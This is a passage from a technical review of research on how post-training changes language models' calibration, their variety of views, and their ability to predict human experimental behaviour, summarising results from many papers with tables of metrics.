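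OpenAI did not describe the training data or the method in any detail, so outsiders could not investigate why GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. The same report shows that accuracy stayed the same or improved. The base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and RLHF improved the score by a large margin on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained the TruthfulQA questions.

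*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, from September 2026, still cites this result for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. A single figure about a model from 2023 is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but newer measurements on open models also suggest it.

### Six pairs of open models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion. They suspected that the chat template might be causing the miscalibration, since earlier researchers had tested assistants only in chat format. To check, they ran each post-trained model twice, once on the plain text that the base model received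 and once with its chat template. The table averages the results over the six models.

| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points, ECE by 13.1 and the Brier score by 6.5, and the template added another 2.7 points of ECE. Post-training alone more than tripled ECE and accounts for about five-sixths of its total rise.

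All six models became more accurate after post-training, but all six got worse on both ECE and the Brier score. The size of the effect varied widely. With the chat template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. This difference suggests that the developers' particular methods matter a great deal, and an average over the six models hides it.

### Saying yes and believing yes

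The main objection to all of these results is that a model's probability of giving an answer may differ from its confidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model's training justifies 70% confidence in answer A and 30% in answer B. A base model that continues text will write A about 70% of the time. An assistant is supposed to give its best answer, so it should write A every time. Its token probability for A is then close to 100%, which makes it 30 points overconfident as measured by ECE, even though it knows as much about the question as the base model does.

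Always answering A is also better for a user who asks once, because it is right 70% of the time, whereas answering in proportion to the odds is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). On this view, researchers are mistaken to read an assistant's token probabilities as its beliefs, although the same reading is harmless for base models, at least on trivia.

If the objection held in its extreme form, a model would give its chosen answer a probability of 1 on every question, and its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate. Gemma 3 4B with the chat template was right 58.1% of the time, so both should be 0.419. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.421 and a Brier score of 0.416. (They describe scoring all four options, but a Brier score averaged over four options could not be that high at this accuracy, so they appear to have scored only the chosen answer.) The larger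 Gemma model also comes close, at 0.245 against an error rate of 0.255. The two Llama models have an ECE of only about half their error rate, so their token probabilities still express some doubt.

A similar calculation works for GPT-4. Because OpenAI counted all four options, a model that put all its probability on one option for every question would have an ECE of half its error rate. Base GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so a model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.068. OpenAI measured 0.074 after RLHF. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers only a subset of the questions and doesn't give the model's accuracy on that subset.

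These matches show that the measured miscalibration is about what a model that always commits to its best answer would produce. They don't show that the model still has information about how likely that answer is to be correct, because a model that had lost this information would produce the same numbers. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test for the information in some other way.

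One way to correct overconfidence is to divide the log-odds between two answers by a temperature T greater than 1, which makes the model's confidence less extreme without changing which answer it favors. At T = 2.5, a confidence of 97% becomes 80%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated at first, but that applying this same temperature to several unrelated tests largely fixed the problem.

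This is good evidence for the objection, because a single temperature can only undo a particular kind of change. In the formula for optimal RLHF, training shifts the log-odds between two answers in proportion to the gap in their rewards. Dividing the log-odds by T reverses this only if the shift was also roughly proportional to the model's original log-odds, meaning that training mostly favored answers the model already considered likely. If the reward had favored answers for reasons unrelated to the model's beliefs, such as charm or agreement with the user, no single temperature would have reversed the shift. But the experiment was quick and used an early model, and according to the paper, more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature cannot fix.

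Later work suggests that the distortion is not uniform. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. It reports improving calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier repair methods on three benchmarks, without losing the benefits of RLHF. Other repairs use the base model's probabilities, as in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). A successful repair does not mean that users now get good calibration, because they see neither the token probabilities nor the correction when they read a chatbot's reply.

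### Confidence stated in words

A fairer test is to ask the model how sure it is. When a user asks for a probability, the helpful reply is an honest number, so the objection doesn't justify an assistant saying 100% when 70% is right.

Early results favored the assistants. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude state their confidence as part of the answer. On TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, the stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, and often cut ECE by about half. This is what the objection predicts. The assistant's choice of words no longer reflects its uncertainty, but it can still report some of that uncertainty when asked. However, the study compared two measures of confidence in the same assistants and did not compare assistants with their base models.

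Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made that second comparison. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and measured its confidence in three ways. First, they asked whether the answer was true and read the probability the model gave to the word "true". Second, they had the model give a percentage. Third, they had it choose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the ECE for each method, averaged over the six models.

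| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-trained models were worse calibrated than base models by every method. This counts against the objection, because asking the models directly did not restore their calibration. The percentages the models stated were also far worse calibrated than their answer probabilities, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues had found.

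Much of the conflict may come from how the two groups asked about confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, including the ones the model would never have chosen. Only one option in four is right, so a model that said 90% to everything would have an ECE of 0.65, not far from the 0.61 that the post-trained models averaged in their chat templates. A model's stated confidence across the four options should total 100%, but when the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. The test therefore measures a tendency to endorse any answer presented, as well as poor knowledge of what is likely. Both are faults of judgment, but a person asking for a confidence level would usually want it for the answer the model gave.

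The same study found that post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as if they had written it, than when the identical answer appeared in the user's turn. The gap averaged 15.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points by percentage and 26.8 points by phrase. It appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. GPT-5.2 also showed a gap, of between 7.6 and 22.2 points.

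This "ownership bias" is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. The paper's explanation is that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been sure. Users can counter the bias by pasting the model's answer back in as their own message and then asking how likely it is to be right. This recovers some calibration without retraining, so part of the overconfidence must come from doubt that was suppressed rather than erased. It doesn't remove the whole gap, though in some cases the corrected models did as well as their base versions or better.

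Most people judge a model's confidence from its tone and never ask for a number. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models prefer phrases that signal certainty over phrases that signal doubt, even when sampled at the maximum temperature. The temperature fix for token probabilities therefore doesn't make the wording less confident. The paper also found a possible cause in a public reward model, which gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with a phrase expressing certainty and −1.86 to hedged ones. A model trained on this reward would learn to state answers plainly, without hedges or emphatic claims of certainty. People in the same study relied on plain answers 86% of the time and on hedged ones less than 10% of the time, so readers treat a plain answer almost exactly as they treat a claim of certainty. This is one reward model from several years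 ago, and developers can also train on rewards that take calibration into account.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

A badly calibrated model is still useful if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overstating every confidence without changing their order can raise ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, so a drop in AUROC is stronger evidence against the elicitation view than a rise in ECE.

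Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found such a drop in Llama 2 7B. They asked the base and chat versions 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, sampled 12 answers per question, and treated the spread in meaning among the answers as the model's uncertainty. The resulting AUROC was lower for the chat model than for the base model on both TriviaQA (0.792 versus 0.875) and Natural Questions (0.681 versus 0.778). They call this AUROC "calibration", but it measures ranking.

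The researchers then spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question. This hardly changed the base model's scores, but it raised the chat model's to 0.836 and 0.731, closing about half the gap. Differences in wording also accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may tie a model's answers too closely to the exact wording of a question. If so, a chat model's apparent certainty is partly specific to that wording, and rephrasing the question reveals some of its uncertainty.

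Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between samples puts assistants at a disadvantage, however. If a model always gives its best answer, the samples agree whether it is right or wrong. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question. All ten fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions for the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, against 1.0% for the base model. Such questions all get the same uncertainty score, so the AUROC on them is 0.500 by construction. Token probabilities still carried some information on those questions, but their AUROC of 0.603 is far too weak to rely on. On mathematics problems, the same token-level signal reached 0.724. Liu is a single independent researcher, and others have yet to confirm the numbers.

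Together with the Llama 2 result, this suggests that some of the lost ranking is an artifact of sampling and some is real. Researchers could settle the proportions by asking base and post-trained versions of the same models the same open questions and applying every reasonable measure of confidence to both, but nobody has done this yet.

For reasoning models, the result also depends on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained further on the same mathematics problems. The first was trained by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions, and the second by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation. The paper measured confidence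 before, during and after the written reasoning, using how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This measure can rank answers but can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version was the worst judge of whether it would solve a problem, with an average AUROC of 0.320, against 0.594 for the model it started from and 0.644 for the distilled version. A score that far below 0.5 means it tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, it became the best judge. When the researchers took a vote among only the most confident tenth of each model's solutions instead of all of them, the reinforcement-learning version improved from 57.4% to 62.8%. The SFT version fell from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled version from 58.5% to 53.5%, because their confidence in finished solutions was a poor guide to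 which were correct.

The reinforcement-learning version thus couldn't usefully estimate a problem's difficulty in advance, but it could judge fairly well afterward whether its own solution had worked. A user who asks a reasoning model whether it can solve a problem may therefore get a worse answer before the model tries than after. The experiment doesn't show whether post-training as a whole eroded the ability to estimate difficulty in advance, because all its models started from a post-trained one. It also covers only mathematics, in one small model.

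### Which training, and which questions

A comparison between a base model and its released assistant can't show which stage of post-training raised the ECE. Calibration also varies greatly among assistants. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 96% to an answer on a medical licensing exam, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

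Studies with intermediate checkpoints mostly trace the problem to the stages that maximize a reward. Nakkiran and colleagues found this for DPO in one Mistral model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested Mistral and Llama models after successive stages on 22,267 questions, and reports that confident errors rose up to 13.7-fold, mainly because of DPO and RLVR. That increase exaggerates the harm, because when a model becomes more confident about everything, its confident errors can increase even if its total errors fall. The stages also always come in the same order, so the measured effect of RLVR applies only to models that have already had other post-training.

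*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids that problem by varying only the training method. In its experiment, the same post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained on identical data by SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while the other two methods pushed confidence toward the extremes. Qwen3's original training had ended with reinforcement learning, so SFT seems to have restored calibration that the earlier training had damaged. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included practice at self-evaluation, so the model may have learned how confident to be on those tasks in particular.

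It is also unclear whether results from multiple-choice tests apply to open questions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested this with 15 pairs of base and post-trained models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They mainly used 421 general-knowledge questions that psychologists had put to older adults, in both multiple-choice and open form. In the multiple-choice form, post-training made calibration worse on many of the measures they tried. In the open form, calibration improved on some measures after post-training, but the post-trained models also answered fewer questions correctly.

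Moore and colleagues mainly studied whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how evenly people's answers were divided among the options, and correlated this with the model's uncertainty. The correlations were weak to moderate, and post-training lowered them on nearly every measure. On the open questions, there was almost no correlation even before post-training. This resemblance to people isn't always desirable, since a well-informed model should be sure of some answers that divide the public. But calibration also got worse, so post-training had not simply replaced human-like uncertainty with more accurate uncertainty.

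The results also depended heavily on the choice of measure. On the multiple-choice questions, every model, including the post-trained ones, had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. But the probability of the chosen letter, the measure closest to OpenAI's, was extremely unreliable for the post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results makes the models look better calibrated than they are. Even so, someone who tested only the probability of the chosen letter would have concluded that these models' output contained no usable information about their uncertainty, when another measure of the same output showed that it did.

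The pattern may not hold for every kind of model, either. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured the calibration of models that answer questions about images, both before and after fine-tuning, and found that it improved on more datasets than it worsened. This is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning always harms calibration, but it isn't much evidence about text-only chatbots, which have a different training history.

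All of these studies use questions with known answers, because neither ECE nor AUROC can be calculated without them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they don't know whether the overconfidence extends to more subjective tasks. Forecasting questions that have since resolved would extend the measurements somewhat, but a philosophical argument or a choice of strategy may never have an outcome to score. A model's confidence could be badly wrong in those cases without affecting either measure.

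## Range of views before and after post-training

Unlike calibration, the range of a model's views can be measured on contested questions, because counting views doesn't require knowing which one is right. But researchers use "diversity" to mean several different things.

Variety of wording is how much the phrasing differs between answers to the same question, and variety of ideas is how much the content differs. A model that made the same argument for compulsory voting in ten different styles would have variety of wording but not of ideas. The spread of opinions in a population is how people divide over a question, and a model reproduces it if its answers divide in the same proportions.

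A model with a narrow range of ideas may overlook important considerations, and one that misrepresents the spread of opinions will mislead anyone who uses it to learn what people think. Variety of wording, by contrast, has little to do with judgment.

### Early findings

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the probability that nine models gave each answer to 1,498 multiple-choice Pew Research survey questions with the share of Americans who chose it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, resembled the public less than the base model davinci did. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and on contentious topics its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Yet it hardly reflected disagreement among liberals, and matched the full spread of their opinions less well than davinci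 did (0.721 against 0.774, where 1 is a perfect match). The nine models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference when the task was following instructions.

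In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used language models to simulate groups of people. They asked the models which color went best with a word, or which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. To simulate different people, they raised the sampling temperature or described a different person in each prompt. No model matched the variety among human participants, and models trained with preference optimization generally showed less variety than comparable models trained without it. In four of the five comparisons, the model without preference optimization was already instruction-tuned, so the study provides little evidence about base models.

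### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, stories and questions about values. For their main measure, they represented the meaning of each answer as a vector and averaged the distance between pairs of answers.

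The checkpoints come from three lines of training: Think, which reasons at length; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, a set of models that received reinforcement learning straight after base training. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
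| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The SFT examples for Think came from only two other models, whereas those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since retraining a narrowed model on any new data might recover some variety. Think's answers remained just as narrow when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, so the reasoning format did not cause the narrowing.

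The August 2026 essay on models for philosophy suggested that RLVR in particular may narrow a model's ideas. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning did little of the narrowing on average, but on grade-school mathematics it removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they had changed so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

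After post-training, Think's stories were more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

The losses in Think were largest on TruthfulQA (79%) and on PRISM (78%), a set of prompts about values and controversial topics. The PRISM result is the most relevant to judgment, but it is hard to interpret. If every answer presented the same full range of views, the distance between answers would be small even though no view was missing. The base model's variety also includes irrelevant or incoherent answers, and questions about values have no answer key that could be used to filter them out.

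A second measure, which used a classifier to detect contradictions, gave a different result. Think's answers to PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing different stances or was inconsistent. They also say that their measures detect narrowing but do not show which perspectives were lost.

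### Larger models and narrower stories

Most assistants are much larger than these Olmo models, and the loss may grow with size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labeled the stories on eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly over more values.

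Stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among post-trained models. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, had already shown this decline with size among post-trained models. Prompts that asked for variety made the output of post-trained models more varied, but still less varied than that of the base models.

Springer and colleagues think that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. In models they trained themselves, variety was lower when the model fit the SFT data better and when there were more SFT examples. They also fine-tuned a model on stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. It wrote about a narrower range of topics when the data covered fewer, as expected from training with log loss.

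The evidence on model size is less consistent in the researchers' own models, which have 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. As size increased, the entropy of the base models rose from 8.24 to 8.56, while the SFT versions stayed roughly level at 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88, so the gap widened only because the base models became more varied. The researchers closed about 85% of the gap in the largest model by having it first write short tags for topic and setting, and preventing SFT from directly training the choice of tags. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions without losing this much variety.

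Stories are a convenient test of a model's range because a good story can be set anywhere, but this also makes them weak evidence about its judgment. An assistant that names every heroine Alice writes dull stories, but it hasn't overlooked anything relevant to a decision.

### Fine-tuning can widen the range

If SFT copies the spread of its data, then varied data should make a narrow model broader. Skobelev and colleagues tested this using "collision", the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. For a model or population that gives answer a with probability p(a), the collision is

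C = Σ p(a)².

If people split 60 to 40 on a question, C is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 95 to 5 has a C of 0.905. The ratio of the model's C to the population's, here 1.74, is above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied.

Averaged over repeated training runs, the model's C exceeds the population's by

variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b,

where p is the population's distribution, b is the model's average error on each answer, and the variance measures how much the model's distribution changes between runs. The first two terms are never negative, so they can only make the model narrower. The third can be negative. Suppose the population splits 60 to 40 but every run produces a model that splits 50 to 50. Then ‖b‖² is 0.02 and 2p·b is −0.04, so C falls to 0.50 and the model is slightly too varied. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in C can't be larger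 than the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where q is the model's distribution. A model that predicts the population closely enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety.

They then fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three opinion surveys, with a demographic group described in each prompt. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave a narrower range of answers than people did, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning narrowed its answers, with a ratio of up to 2.22 on one American survey. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, both Qwen models initially gave more varied solutions than human programmers, and both Gemma models gave less varied ones. Fine-tuning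 moved all four toward the human level.

The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so this did not compare base and post-trained models. It does show that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's range of views, and that the result depends on the model and the data. But developers don't normally train an assistant on thousands of people's conflicting survey answers. They collect good answers, often one per prompt, and a model that fits those closely will express a narrow range of views.

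A model can also have a ratio of 1 when its opinions differ from people's. If people favor a policy by 60 to 40 and the model opposes it by 60 to 40, the ratio is 1.

### Lost variety that was bad answers

A model that gives wrong answers in many different ways scores well on most diversity measures. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's loss of diversity came from removing errors by comparing the variety among all 16 answers with the variety among the correct ones. The share of the loss that persisted among correct answers was under 10% on one coding test (HumanEval), 38% on another (MBPP), 57 to 64% on mathematics and 83% on prompts with checkable instructions about format. The rest came from removing errors, so both sides of the dispute are partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

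Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the answers are good. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 attempts at each. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their results differed. On this measure, which the paper calls effective semantic diversity, post-trained models scored higher than base models, and models with preference optimization scored higher than those with supervised fine-tuning alone.

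Among valid programs, however, the models with preference optimization generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Both results can be true at once. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, all of them different. A post-trained model also writes 32, of which 28 are valid, but only 14 of those are different. The post-trained model has produced more distinct valid programs, even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

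Shypula and colleagues found a similar advantage for post-trained models on stories, which seems to conflict with the narrowing that Springer and colleagues measured. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. For each pair of stories, Shypula and colleagues multiplied the two quality ratings by how dissimilar the stories were. Two base-model stories rated 0.3 for quality and 0.9 for dissimilarity would score 0.08, while two post-trained stories rated 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for dissimilarity would score 0.26. The post-trained pair would score higher because of its quality, despite being less than half as varied. The ratings also came from GPT-4.1 mini, a post-trained model, which may give higher ratings to the kind of story that post-training produces.

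The right measure depends on how the model is used. Someone who reads only one or two answers should want the bad ones removed, while someone who can generate hundreds and discard most of them should care more about variety among the good answers, where preference optimization did worse than SFT. For philosophy or strategy, it is also unclear what should count as valid, because arguments have no test comparable to checking that a program runs without error, which is a low bar but an objective one.

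### Several views in one answer

The other reply to the erosion view is that post-training may move the variety of views from across separate answers into each answer. Researchers distinguish distributional pluralism, in which different sampled answers express different views, from Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents a range of reasonable views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training replaces the first with the second.

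One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short controversial questions, sampling five answers per question. The chat model's answers were about 11 times as long on average and shared much more vocabulary with one another. GPT-4 sorted each answer into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and its stance varied less between samples. A measure that only compared samples would show a loss of diversity, even though individual answers covered more of the debate.

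Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice, to check whether the chat model had lost useful content from the base model's answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully the chat model's answer covered the same information. Answers that the chat model covered poorly also tended to be unhelpful, so little that GPT-4 considered useful was lost. This is good evidence that much of the apparent loss on ordinary questions is harmless, but weaker evidence about unusual ideas, because GPT-4 is also post-trained and may rate an unfamiliar but valuable point as unhelpful.

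Lake and colleagues then tried to get chat-style answers from the base model by putting example answers and a summary of the chat model's reply in the prompt. The closest of five base-model answers was nearly as similar to the chat model's answer as the chat model's answers were to one another (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended questions, and 0.31 against 0.36 on the controversial ones). They take this as evidence that post-training selects behavior the base model already had. But because the prompt supplied the gist of the answer, the experiment shows that the base model could write such an answer, which is easier than working out what to include.

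Presenting both sides isn't always better. The controversial questions range from whether the gender wage gap is a myth to whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Giving both sides of the second question equal weight would be a failure of judgment, and a plain "no" would be better. The label "both" also doesn't distinguish answers that weigh the two sides from answers that only list them.

### One question, ten answers

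Suppose a researcher asks a base model and an assistant ten times each whether voting should be compulsory. The numbers are invented to show how the scoring works.

Four of the base model's answers argue that compulsory voting would make politicians pay attention to people who rarely vote. Two argue that people have a right to abstain, and one argues that reluctant voters would choose carelessly. Another rejects the question and says the real problem is how hard it is to register. The remaining two turn into lists of quiz questions.

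Nine of the assistant's ten answers include the argument about neglected voters, the right to abstain, and the worry about careless choices. The tenth replaces the third point with the view that voting should be compulsory only if ballots include "none of the above".

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that address the question | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Distinct positions per answer, on average | 0.8 | 3 |
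| Distinct positions across all ten answers | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs of answers that present the same positions | 7 of 45 | 36 of 45 |

The two models offer the same number of positions in total, although the assistant looks far narrower by the last row, which is closest to how most diversity measures work. Each of the assistant's answers presents three positions. Someone reading the base model's answers in random order would need to read about five, on average, to find three different positions.

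The base model and the assistant produced the same number of positions, but the content differed. Only the base model suggested that the question was aimed at the wrong problem, and only the assistant suggested changing the ballot. If the base model's point about registration is the most important one, the assistant's users have lost something that counting positions would not show.

The table also leaves out the verdicts. The base model's answers favored compulsory voting in four cases and opposed it in three. If all ten of the assistant's answers favor it, the assistant has kept a range of considerations but always weighs them the same way. A study would need to score both coverage and verdicts to show that the verdicts had narrowed while the arguments remained varied.

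### When narrowing harms judgment

When a question has a right answer, narrowing the range of answers helps if the model settles on the right one and harms otherwise. Think's answers to grade-school mathematics problems vary little mostly because it gets the problems right. On TruthfulQA, however, choosing the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every Olmo model, because the answers converged on misconceptions. A user who asks again to check an answer may get the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

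Variety can also make a weaker model more useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, although the base model was still less accurate. This works only when errors are scattered and there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as a vote or a checker. A person looking for a new argument has to judge the ideas themselves, so a base model's extra variety is less useful to someone who can't tell which ones are good.

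On an open question, a narrower range of views harms judgment when a consideration that could change the conclusion no longer appears in the model's answers, even when the question is asked repeatedly. It is an improvement if the model stops giving irrelevant or incoherent answers, or if one answer covers views that used to be spread across several. Giving the same verdict every time is harder to assess. It makes an assistant more consistent for each user, but if millions of people consult the same assistant, it pushes them all in the same direction, and any error in how the assistant weighs the arguments affects all of them.

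A narrower range of views makes a model worse for estimating public opinion. The proportion of people who hold each view matters much less when someone wants advice, because a view held by 5% of people may deserve half the answer if its arguments are strong, or none of it if they are poor. A model that reproduced the 5% exactly would be wrong in both cases.

The studies don't show whether post-training removes good considerations on contested questions or presents them more efficiently. Karouzos and colleagues measured a large loss on value questions but could not identify the missing views. Lake and colleagues looked for missing views and found that little of value was lost, but they studied small models from 2023 and used GPT-4 to judge what was useful. A better test would count the considerations within and across answers at every checkpoint of one model, and have people who know the subject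 judge whether the missing ones mattered.

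## Base and post-trained models compared with human judges

Researchers can also test a model's judgment by comparing it with people's. Psychologists have recorded how participants in experiments reasoned, took risks, treated strangers and settled moral dilemmas, and researchers can give models the same tasks. Unlike opinion surveys, which record the views people state, these experiments also show how people reach decisions. If a model becomes less like the participants after post-training, it may have lost good judgment, or it may have stopped making mistakes that people often make.

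### Predicting what people did

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each entry is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and how they responded. In one task, participants press one key if a compound is an English word, like "seaplane", and another if it isn't, like "bunkpunk". Other tasks include gambles, memory tests, logic problems, economic games and moral dilemmas.

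The researchers had each model read the transcripts and recorded the probability p it gave to each response the participant made. The model's score is the average of −log p, the same loss as in pretraining but applied only to the participants' responses, so a lower score means the model predicts people better. The score does not measure whether people's decisions were right or what the model would decide if asked for advice.

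Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the base and post-trained models divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaged across experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

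These effects are consistent but small. With a d of 0.11, a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model would be worse than one from the base model 53% of the time, rather than 50%, if both models' scores followed bell curves of equal width. An average over many kinds of experiment could hide larger effects in some of them.

The gap has grown in newer Qwen models. The average d for instruction-tuned versions was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved at predicting people over the same period, so the gap could have widened without the instruction-tuned ones getting worse. The trend comes from a single developer, which has not released base versions of its largest recent models. Qwen2.5-72B, an older base model, predicted people best overall.

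Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the post-trained models' worse scores. It would worsen a model's score even when the model agreed with its base version about the most likely choice, but it wouldn't make the model's top predictions match people's choices less often. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models' top predictions did match people's choices less often than the base models' did. This result doesn't show how much of the gap overconfidence explains, but scoring the models again after adjusting each one's temperature would give an estimate.

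Prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results use plain text for all models, because the instruction-tuned models predicted people even less well with their chat templates.

### Why two studies disagree about simple choices

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, but Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people better in one-shot games and simple lotteries. Both studies use one-shot games from the same earlier research, so the difference probably comes from how they tested the models.

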